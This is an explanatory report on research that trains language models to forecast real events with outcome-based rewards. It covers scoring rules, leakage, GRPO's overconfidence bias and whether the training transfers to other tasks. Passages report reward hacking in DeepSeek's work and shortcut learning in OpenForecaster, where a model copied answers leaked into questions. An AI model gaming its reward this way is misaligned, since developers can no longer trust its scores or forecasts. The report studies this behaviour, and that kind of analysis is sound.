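# Training language models to forecast real events, and whether it makes them more capable in general

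## Forecasting as a training task, and the worry it raises

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further before release, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score from an outside source, and is trained to make higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. During 2025, several research groups began to base the score on real events. They ask a model whether a rocket will launch by a certain date, or who will become prime minister, look up what happened, and reward the model according to how good its forecast was.

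Most of this work aims to benefit the public. Governments and companies already rely on forecasts, but skilled human forecasters are few, and a model that forecast well could answer far more questions than they can. The work falls under epistemic AI, which is AI built to help people form accurate beliefs and make better decisions. It is an open question whether the training teaches only forecasting or also makes a model more capable at things nobody set out to teach it.

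### Questions with a date and a rule

A forecasting question is a question about a future event with a stated date and stated rules for deciding the answer. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample about SpaceX's largest rocket: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" Under its rules, the answer is Yes only if the rocket leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. The question opened on 17 April and resolved three days later, when Starship lifted off. A question resolves when its answer becomes known and is recorded. The rules matter as much as the question, because without the word "intact" people could disagree about whether a rocket that exploded a metre off the ground had achieved liftoff.

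Websites such as Metaculus publish thousands of these questions, as do prediction markets such as Polymarket, where users trade on outcomes with real money. Many people forecast each question, and the site combines their answers into a crowd forecast, which is hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all users did better than that of the best five, ten or thirty.

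### How past events can stand in for future ones

People cannot practise forecasting on history, because they know how it turned out. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, give the example of judging, from the viewpoint of 1980, how likely the Soviet Union was to collapse, which nobody today can do without hindsight.

Researchers can ask a language model to forecast events that have already happened, because its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed once training ends. The date after which it has seen no training text is its knowledge cutoff, and everything later is the future for that model. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a cutoff of 30 November 2023. The question, dated 12 December 2023, asks whether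 SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The answer became Yes on 14 March 2024. A researcher working a year later can put the question to the model as if it were still open and score the reply at once, then do the same with ten thousand others in an afternoon. Using such questions to test a forecaster is called backtesting.

The method fails if information about the outcome reaches the model before it forecasts. This is called leakage, and it can happen through the question, the search results or the training text. Search results are a common route because researchers give the model recent news articles to help it forecast. News sites update old articles, and search rankings reflect what later turned out to matter, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues avoided live search in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) and used fixed monthly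 snapshots of the news. Other leaks are harder to spot. Halawi and colleagues wanted forecasts from several dates for each question, close together at first and further apart later. They spaced these dates between the question's opening and its scheduled closing date, rather than the date it actually resolved. A question like "will this happen by June?" can resolve early only if the event happens, so spacing the dates up to the actual resolution would have hinted at a Yes.

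Questions also become less useful for training as new models come out. Each one has a later cutoff, so it may recall events that were still in the future for its predecessor, in which case training on them doesn't encourage it to search or reason. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff, in which an older model can be trained on more past events but starts out as a worse forecaster.

### Scoring a probability

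The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Take ten questions for which the available evidence supports a probability of 70%, and suppose that seven of the ten events do happen.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Gap between stated probability and frequency |
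|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | 0.25 | 20 points |
| 70% on all ten | 0.21 | none |
| 90% on all ten | 0.25 | 20 points |
| 100% on all ten | 0.30 | 30 points |
| 90% on the seven that happen, 10% on the other three | 0.01 | 10 points |

A forecaster who cannot tell the ten questions apart does best by saying 70% for each. More generally, if an event has probability p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Many natural-looking measures are not proper. If the same ten questions are scored by plain distance, |f − o|, forecasting 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while forecasting 100% gives only 0.30. Training on that measure would push a model towards false certainty.

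The table's last column measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Researchers often report it as expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bands and averages the gap in each. A model can become better calibrated without learning anything more about the world. The forecaster who says 70% ten times is perfectly calibrated without knowing which events will happen. The forecaster in the bottom row knows exactly which will happen but is slightly underconfident, and so less well calibrated.

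### From Autocast to selected reasoning

Zou and colleagues built Autocast, an early data set for training and testing models on such questions. It contains 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model is given only what a person could have read at the time. Their best model answered 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the human crowd's last forecast before each question closed was right 92% of the time.

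Halawi and colleagues came much nearer to the crowd two years later, and they used outcomes to choose what the model should learn from. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write out reasoning and a probability for past questions, varying the instructions and news articles to get 16 attempts for each question and date. They kept only attempts with a better Brier score than the crowd's and, to discourage overconfidence, dropped any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. This left 13,253 of 73,632 attempts. They then fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent, training it further to reproduce their reasoning. On 914 later questions the whole system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. It scored 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.206 without either the fine-tuned model or the news search, so most of the improvement came from reading the news. Fine-tuning improved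 the score by 0.007, and each score had a standard error of about 0.002 to 0.003.

Both are now out of date. Autocast's test questions end in mid-2022, long before the training cutoffs of current models, so it now tests memory rather than forecasting. Halawi and colleagues used models that are several generations old, and reinforcement learning has partly replaced their training method. That method trained the model only on forecasts close to the crowd's, so the model had little chance to learn when the crowd is wrong. It also learned nothing from the roughly 60,000 attempts that the filter discarded.

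### Rewards that a program can check

The reward in reinforcement learning for language models used to come mostly from a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced it with a function that gives a fixed reward when an answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward is verifiable if it can be checked automatically, as with a proof, a unit test or a resolved forecasting question.

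The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). For mathematics, the model writes its final answer in a set format and a rule compares it with the known solution. For programming, the system runs the code against test cases. Neither check grades the reasoning that leads to the answer. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

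The algorithm behind this result is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several complete attempts at the same question, called rollouts, and each receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts above the average more likely and those below it less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the model. Earlier methods needed a second large network to estimate how well the model should do on a question. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

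*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score with its sign flipped as the reward, so that higher is better. Suppose that four rollouts give an event probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.64, which average −0.225. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives weights of about +0.88, +0.55, +0.26 and −1.69. The update makes the first three rollouts more likely and the last less likely.

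The 90% rollout gets the biggest boost whether it came from careful argument or a lucky guess. If the event had not happened, the 20% rollout would have got the biggest boost. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's answers according to how the event turned out, without grading the reasoning. On any one question it favours extreme forecasts. It can favour honest probabilities only over many questions, and even then dividing by the standard deviation can distort the result, as Turtel and colleagues found.

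### Why forecasting looked like the next source

Mathematics and code suit this kind of training because a computer can mark the answers. A computer can also mark forecasts against a record of what happened, and new events keep providing more answers. Zou and colleagues noted in 2022 that forecasting questions are hard to answer but later become easy to mark, whereas people may be unable to tell which of two answers to a deep problem in philosophy or basic science is better. Chandak and colleagues point out that correct, detailed reasoning about future events is hard to collect, since people also find forecasting hard, and that reinforcement learning needs only the outcome. In 2025, Lee and colleagues argued that the time was right for large-scale training.

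Reward is less closely tied to good reasoning in forecasting than in mathematics. A correct mathematical solution stays correct, but a model that gives an event a 20% chance isn't wrong just because the event happens. Lee and colleagues say that reaching a right answer without sound steps is nearly impossible in mathematics or programming, while a forecaster can earn reward by leaning towards 0% or 100% and being lucky. Chandak and colleagues similarly object that bad reasoning has an even chance of landing on the right side of a yes-or-no question. This matters for any claim about general gains, because the weaker the link between good reasoning and reward, the less reason there is to expect training to improve reasoning rather than teach the model to give sensible numbers.

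### The worry, and four things it could mean

A project that trains models to forecast in order to improve public judgement might also train general reasoning and planning that carry over to dangerous uses. Chandak and colleagues write that a very good forecaster would need to reason about uncertainty, search efficiently for new information and soundly update a world model, which is an internal representation of how a situation changes, including under different actions. They call these long-standing problems on the way to general intelligence and suggest that larger-scale training "may lead to emergent improvements" in them. Lee and colleagues hope that forecasting skill will help AI agents choose strategies and help automated scientists judge which experiments deserve resources. Both groups present these as benefits, but a system that is better at anticipating rivals, regulators and experiments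 could also help people with harmful aims, which would make the work dual-use. How seriously to take this worry depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not trained on.

People may mean any of four things by "general gains" from forecasting, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

1. Calibration on other tasks. After forecasting training, the model's stated confidence also fits its accuracy better on, say, science exam questions. Chandak and colleagues report a gain of this kind, and propose using it to have a model answer "I do not know" when its confidence is low. As the ten questions above show, such a gain need not involve any new knowledge or skill at reasoning.

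2. Better research behaviour. The model looks for more useful evidence, handles conflicting sources better and stops when it has enough. Training can reward this directly only if the model does its own searching. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both placed news material in the prompt, so their reward never acted on the choice of what to look up.

3. A general world model. Good forecasts are weak evidence of one, because correlations are often enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm, yet forcing the needle down will not bring rain, and a model could forecast well from base rates and recent headlines without representing what causes what. Better evidence would come from questions about what happens if someone intervenes, or from situations unlike those in training.

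4. Better planning of its own actions. Here the model has a goal and must choose and order the steps that lead to it, for instance in a software project or a negotiation. A forecaster in training faces nothing like this, since its answer to a question about a rocket launch has no effect on the rocket. Predicting well may still help a model that later has to act, and most of the concern about dangerous capabilities rests on that possibility.

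## Lightning Rod Labs: prediction-market outcomes as the reward

Lightning Rod Labs generates forecasting questions and trains language models on them. Its researchers led the work on *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, which supplied the worked example of a Brier reward in the last section. The paper uses a small model and a large set of questions, and grew out of a simpler experiment that the company published in February 2025.

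### Learning from pairs of forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and used 9,800 of them for training. The two models, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each had 14 billion parameters. Each model read a summary of recent news, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. The researchers then asked it the same question again, up to four times, until it gave a different probability. Of the two forecasts, the one nearer to the outcome counted as better, so if the event did not happen, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%.

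They trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to write the other. They also trained control models on the same pairs with the winners picked at random, so the controls were exposed to the same news and reasoning but learned nothing from how events turned out. The Brier scores below come from 2,300 questions that resolved later than any in the training set.

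| Model | Before training | Random winners | Real winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196 without training on forecasts. A third of Phi-4's gain appeared even in the control with random winners. The researchers suspect that Phi-4, which has the earlier knowledge cutoff, was picking up facts from the news summaries.

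Ranking ignores how much better the winning forecast was. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the higher of any two forecasts wins seven times in ten, whether the pair is 60% and 65% or 90% and 95%. Enough training on such pairs would push forecasts towards 100% for every likely event and towards 0% for every unlikely one. The trained models did become bolder. The share of the DeepSeek model's forecasts that landed within about 22 points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, while the share that missed by more than 70 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The overall score improved, so the bolder forecasts helped on these questions.

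### The set-up of the main experiment

In the main experiment, Turtel and colleagues kept the small DeepSeek model and used the Brier score as the reward, so the reward depended on how far off each forecast was. They began with 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each one, they picked a random forecast date between the question's opening and its scheduled close, and a search service supplied news headlines from before that date. The February experiment had used news from 14 days before each question resolved, which could have leaked information, because a real forecaster doesn't know when a question will resolve.

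For a second round, Lightning Rod Labs added 100,000 questions written by its own system. *FutureWorld* (2026), a later training system for forecasters, describes the combined set as over 110,000 Polymarket events, but only the first 10,000 came from Polymarket.

The model trained on each question once, in chronological order. Most training repeats its data several times, but here a second pass caused severe overfitting because the model had already learned the outcomes.

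The test set holds 1,265 Polymarket questions, and the researchers took three precautions against leakage:

- Every test forecast has a date after the last training question resolved.
- Every test question had a scheduled closing date that had already passed when they built the set, so questions that resolved early with a Yes could not skew it.
- OpenAI's o3 model read the headlines and flagged any that contained information from after the forecast date, and the researchers dropped those questions.

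### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks the score

The researchers compared two main algorithms, GRPO and ReMax. They ran GRPO both in its standard form, which divides by the group's standard deviation, and without that division. ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of how well the model should do on the question, instead of the group average, and also does not divide. The division made a large difference to the results.

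Subtracting the group average is harmless, since it takes the same amount from every rollout. Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble because the standard deviation depends on how the event turned out. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and four rollouts give 0.68, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.72, so the model is already about right. The standard deviation of their rewards is 0.0095 if the event happens and 0.022 if it does not, because the Brier score gets steeper as a forecast gets further from the outcome. The table shows the lowest and the highest rollout.

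| | Rollout at 0.68 | Rollout at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%): reward minus group average | −0.012 | +0.012 |
| Event does not happen (30%): reward minus group average | +0.028 | −0.028 |
| Average over both cases | about 0 | about 0 |
| Event happens: after dividing | −1.28 | +1.25 |
| Event does not happen: after dividing | +1.26 | −1.27 |
| Average over both cases | −0.52 | +0.49 |

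Without the division, the averages are almost exactly zero and the model stays where it is, as it should under a proper scoring rule. The event usually happens, but when it doesn't, the rewards move more than twice as far, and the two effects cancel. Dividing makes the movements the same size in both cases, so the rarer outcome loses its extra weight and the update favours the 0.72 rollout because it does better in the more common outcome.

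The size of the pull follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true probability, and let the model's forecasts cluster tightly around m. Near m, a small rise in the forecast changes the reward at a rate of 2(1 − m) if the event happens and −2m if it does not. The group's standard deviation is therefore proportional to 1 − m in the first case and to m in the second. Dividing by it gives the first case a weight of 1/(1 − m) and the second a weight of 1/m. With those weights, the average reward for a forecast f is, up to a constant factor,

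−[p/(1 − m)] (1 − f)² − [(1 − p)/m] f².

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the forecast that earns the most:

f* = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)].

When p and m are both 0.7, f* is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84, so the update pulls a model that already reports the right probability, 0.7, up towards 0.84.

The target then moves with the model. Written as odds, the formula is f*/(1 − f*) = [p/(1 − p)] × [m/(1 − m)], so when m = 0.7 the target's odds are 7/3 times the model's current odds. Once the model reports 0.84, the target is about 0.92. At 0.92 it is about 0.96, and the forecast keeps rising toward 1. For events with a probability below 0.5, the forecast drifts to zero in the same way. At exactly 0.5, the target equals the model's current forecast. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, leads to the same formula.

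The problem with ranking follows from the same calculation. In a group of two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation always gives +1 to the better and −1 to the worse, however close their rewards are. The February models trained on this comparison.

Mathematics does not have this problem because a sum has the same answer every time. The division changes how strongly each question counts, but training still favors the right answer.

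Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified the bias and tested it in two experiments, using the logarithmic score as the reward. In the first, a toy experiment, they made up 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability, and trained a minimal model that only picked a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. With standard GRPO, the model ended up picking 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

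The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and results from a large gene-editing study. The model had to estimate the chance that turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in the cell. Standard GRPO had a calibration error of 0.292, compared with 0.036 for the version without division. In both experiments, the model favored the correct outcome on nearly the same share of questions under every method (about 75% in the first and 67% to 68% in the second), so a developer who tracked only that share would have missed the poor calibration.

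*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to questions with several possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### Guarding against zeros and gibberish

Turtel and colleagues saw the same drift in their own models. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event with the French president, the model called the probability "astronomically low" and answered 0.000. When they trained without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

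Removing the division exposed a different fault. Some answers switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a sentence, and others broke off into fragments. The researchers responded with a set of guards:

- An answer without a readable probability received the worst possible Brier score, 1.0. In the final tests it received 0.25, the score for saying 50%.
- A separate scorer took reward away for stray foreign-language passages, for nonsense text and for a missing explanation.
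- The scorer could also add some reward for a good explanation.
- Limits on length and a rule for stopping early kept long runs stable.

Because of the bonus, part of the reward could come from a judgement of the explanation rather than from outcomes. With the guards in place and 100,000 extra questions, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Garbled passages became rarer but did not disappear.

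### Accuracy and calibration

The best model was trained with ReMax on the larger set of questions, and its seven forecasts per question were combined into one. All the scores below are for the same 1,265 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
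| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the distance between the original model and the market. The gain over the original model is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The lead over o1 is much less certain, at 0.011 (p < 0.05), and the GRPO model's lead of 0.010 is not significant at that level. Turtel and colleagues describe the result as the same accuracy as o1 in their introduction and as significantly better in their results section. The first description is safer. They also counted o1 as a frontier model, but it is now several generations old.

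The 95% interval for the ReMax score runs from 0.178 to 0.203, which includes o1's 0.202. The difference can still be statistically significant because both models answered the same questions. A surprising outcome worsens both models' scores, and comparing them question by question removes that shared noise.

With only the first 10,000 questions and without combining forecasts, ReMax scored 0.199. The score improved to 0.190 after two changes made together, using eleven times as many questions and combining seven forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this last part of the gain.

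### How little one outcome reveals

A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, so a test of 1,265 questions is smaller than it sounds. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster gives 0.7 and another 0.6. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster wins by 0.07. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses by 0.13. On average the better forecaster is ahead by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

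The gap on any one question swings by far more than that. In general, when one forecaster states the true probability p and another is off by d, the average gap in Brier score is d² and its standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)). Here the standard deviation is about 0.09, nine times the average. The standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, and it equals the gap itself after

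n = 4p(1 − p)/d²

questions. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.1, n is 84. Even then the better forecaster has a fair chance of being behind. A gap of two standard errors, the usual minimum for a claim, needs four times as many questions.

| Difference between the forecasts | Questions for one standard error | Questions for two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84 | 336 |
| 5 points | 336 | 1,344 |
| 2 points | 2,100 | 8,400 |

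By this measure, 1,265 questions are just enough to distinguish two forecasters who consistently differ by five points. The trained model's gain of 0.025 over the original is clear, since it is as large as the benefit of removing a consistent 16-point error. Its lead of 0.011 over o1 is less than half as large. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but Polymarket often lists several about the same event.

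The same noise affects training. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, then three times in ten it won't happen, and a rollout that predicted 0.6 will earn a higher reward than one that predicted 0.7. The difference in reward is also larger in those cases than when the event happens and the 0.7 rollout scores higher.

### Betting against the market

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trades on Polymarket, where a share in an outcome pays $1 if that outcome occurs. When the model's probability was above the market price, the simulation bought one share at that price plus a cent for costs. When it was below, the simulation bet the other way. Across the 1,265 questions, the ReMax model made $52, or about four cents a question, and o1 made $39. The researchers reported a return of over 10% for ReMax.

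A model with a clearly worse Brier score than the market can still make money, because which way it bets depends only on whether its forecast is above or below the market price. If its forecast uses a little information that the price does not reflect, it will bet the right way slightly more often.

The first version of the paper used a larger set of 3,132 questions for this simulation. Each model bet only when its expected edge exceeded its own calibration error. ReMax made $127, o1 $92 and the untrained DeepSeek model $72. ReMax's lead over o1 was about $36, with a 95% interval from $2 to $69. Profit per trade did not differ significantly between any models. If the bets in the published test varied as much, ReMax's $13 lead over o1 there would have a standard error of roughly $11, so it could easily be luck.

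The untrained model made $72 in the simulation, so part of the simulated profit has a source other than training. One possible source is that the simulation trades at the last quoted price, and in a quiet market nobody may still be willing to sell at that price. Nearly all of ReMax's edge came from markets without a clear favourite. The edge was about ten points where the market gave its favourite a 50% to 65% chance, four points at 65% to 80%, and zero above that.

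### Future-as-Label

In January 2026 the company published a cleaner version of the method in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). The company trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions that a pipeline had generated from dated news. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined each outcome from later news. It had no access to the forecasts, so its mistakes could add noise but could not favour any particular answer. The reward was the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Training used GRPO with four rollouts per question and no division by the standard deviation.

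The researchers tested the model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. All test forecasts were dated February 2025 or later, after the training period.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
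| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained model from the same family that was seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped slightly on one test and hurt on the other, so combining forecasts cannot explain the gain. The Metaculus result also shows that the skill carried over from machine-written questions to ones written by people, though these were still forecasting questions.

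Before training, the model did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%. Much of its error came from poor calibration. The Brier score includes a miscalibration term, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. This term is at least the square of the expected calibration error, so on Metaculus it was at least 0.047 before training. If the gap was about the same size across all the probability bands, the term fell by about 0.036, which is more than half of the total gain of 0.068. The same estimate also gives more than half for the generated questions. A developer could get some of that gain without reinforcement learning, by measuring a model's overconfidence and correcting its probabilities afterwards.

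The 14-billion-parameter model, by contrast, started with a calibration error of only 0.089, and by the same estimate better calibration accounts for about a sixth of its gain. The rest came from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, or from averaging seven separate forecasts, which reduces randomness.

### Two specialised forecasters

The company then applied the method to narrower subjects. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to predict whether risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission come about. Training improved the model's score from 0.238, worse than a naive baseline's 0.224, to 0.198, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.199. After training, its calibration error was 0.029, compared with GPT-5's 0.081.

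Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 4,972 questions about monthly indexes of trade disruption. Each question asks whether the index for a country or a product will rise next month by more than one standard deviation of its past changes. On 452 later questions, the trained model scored 0.079, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.120 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.143 before training. Always giving the average rate from the training period, which ignores the news, scored 0.095. Among the 10% of questions that each model rated most likely to see such a rise, the rise occurred in about 35% of the trained model's picks and 9% of GPT-5's. It occurred in 10% of all the test questions, so GPT-5's picks were no better than chance.

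### What the experiments show about general ability

Turtel and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model only on forecasting questions, and the same is true of their preference-training experiment, Future-as-Label and the supply-chain study. None of them tested the models on mathematics, science, programming or planning before and after training, so the results cannot show whether training improved, damaged or did not affect those abilities. Damage is a real possibility, because one version of the training produced mixed languages and broken sentences, and traces of this remained despite the guards.

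The supply-chain study comes closest to providing evidence about reasoning. Turtel and colleagues had a language model check each written forecast for six habits, such as starting from a base rate or revising a first estimate. The average forecast showed 2.8 of the six before training and 5.2 after. Explicit forecasting models, such as assuming that a trend will continue, appeared in 25% of answers before training and 96% after. Nobody had asked the model to use these habits, so the increase came from the reward.

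These habits may still be specific to the task. Every question in that study asks whether an index will rise by more than one standard deviation, which suits a simple statistical model well. If monthly changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, such a rise would happen about 16% of the time, and in the training data it happened 14.9% of the time. Connecting particular news to the outcome would be more useful elsewhere, but that habit only increased from 67% of answers to 70%. The checker also recorded only whether each habit was present, not whether the model used it correctly. Bereket and Leskovec give a similar caution about their gene-editing model, whose well-calibrated predictions "do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty" in the text it writes before answering.

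## OpenForecaster: questions written from the news, and a test on other benchmarks

Unlike Turtel and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues also tested their trained model on science exams and a factual quiz, so their experiment gives more direct evidence on whether forecasting training helps on other tasks. They made their model, OpenForecaster, by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that already reasons at length before it answers. The training set, OpenForesight, has 52,183 questions that other language models wrote from news articles. The main practical finding of *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is that careless versions of the same data made the model worse.

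The questions are open-ended. The model has to give a name and state how likely that answer is to be right, rather than judge whether a given candidate will win. Prediction markets rarely include such questions, and people have to write each market question by hand. Market questions also tend to be about a few subjects. In a post about the model, *OpenForecaster*, the group points out that sport accounts for 81% of the questions in ProphetArena, a benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

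### From article to question

DeepSeek-v3, a general-purpose language model, wrote three questions about each of 248,321 English-language news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Each question had background, rules for deciding the answer, a resolution date and the answer itself, usually one to three words copied from the article. The same method turned a Guardian live blog of 17 July 2025 into a question about who would become Ukraine's prime minister by that day (Yulia Svyrydenko). A different model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked and edited the questions, and the researchers then applied simple filters.

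| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 writes three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Llama-4-Maverick rejects questions that are ambiguous, look backwards or go beyond the article | 295,274 |
| Llama-4-Maverick keeps the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Llama-4-Maverick rewrites passages that reveal the answer, and a text search removes questions that still contain it | 150,500 |
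| The group drops numeric answers | 62,279 |
| The group drops questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

The numeric filter removed more than half of the remaining questions. About 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places, so OpenForecaster was trained on almost no questions about quantities such as vote shares or prices.

The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents a question. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the source article along with each question, and it answered 95% correctly. This confirms that the articles contain the answers, but not that anyone was uncertain about them beforehand. One of the published sample questions asks which country will host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, although Brazil's selection had been public since 2023. Another asks who will receive the water from the Lesotho–Botswana transfer scheme. The answer is Botswana,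 which the group may have reintroduced into the question when shortening the samples for print.

The model may also have remembered the answers to some training questions, which start in January 2024. Qwen3's developer has not published the model's knowledge cutoff, and when the group asked the models for it, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. The test questions are safer because they resolved after the developer released the model in April 2025.

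### What leakage did to the model

Although Chandak and colleagues had instructed DeepSeek-v3 not to give away the answers, more than 40% of the questions that Llama-4-Maverick selected contained the answer. Llama-4-Maverick replaced the revealing words with general ones. A text search then removed only 6,760 questions, about a tenth of those that had contained the answer.

To see how much the cleaning mattered, the group trained Qwen3-8B with identical settings on three versions of the data. They compared the results on the validation set they used for design decisions, which had 207 questions from July 2025 Guardian articles.

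| Training questions | Effect on forecasting |
|---|---|
| 30,000, unedited | Worse than before training |
| 30,000, with leaks removed | Better than before training |
| 10,000, after every step | Better still, with a third of the data and training steps |

Chandak and colleagues suspect shortcut learning, in which a model earns its reward through a trick that works only in training. If a question's background already names the new prime minister, a rollout that copies the name earns the full reward however poor its reasoning, and one that weighs up the candidates can't score higher. Training therefore favours picking a name out of the question and stating it confidently, so the model gives confident wrong answers when questions no longer contain the answer.

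The text search catches only the literal answer, so subtler hints remain. One question asks who will give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitors. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the articles it had read described her earlier demand to the university. Later in training it answered Marco Rubio, correctly, with 70% confidence. It had noticed that the question's background mentions the Secretary of State, which takes better reading but no foresight. The model also wrote that Rubio had held the office in 2024, a year too early, but this mistake did not affect its reward.

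### News that stops a month early

The forecaster receives passages from news articles along with each question. The group cut about a million articles from 60 outlets into passages of 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. An embedding model turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The five passages closest to the question go into the prompt. Only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date are used.

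The gap protects against late reporting. The pipeline dates a question by the day the article came out, or by an earlier date if DeepSeek-v3 proposed one. News outlets sometimes cover an event long after it happened, so the recorded date can be too late. Without a gap, the search could return an article published between the event and the recorded date, containing the answer. A one-month gap prevents most of this, though the answer could still leak if the recorded date is more than a month late.

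The drawback is that the model works from outdated news. When asked who will lead the Tour de France after stage eight, it has no results from the first seven stages. Retrieval still raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models the group tried, and using more than five passages added little. During training, each prompt included a random number of passages from zero to five, so training also covered answering without any news.

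### Why the model learned to answer "Unknown"

For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. A small language model grades whether the answer matches the true one, treating "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same. The group checked the grading by hand and agreed with it in over 95% of cases.

Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score to this format, and in their version higher is better. The score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Zero confidence always scores 0, and full confidence scores either 1 or −1. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected score is

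2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The average score is highest, at p², when q equals p, so the rule is proper and rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly.

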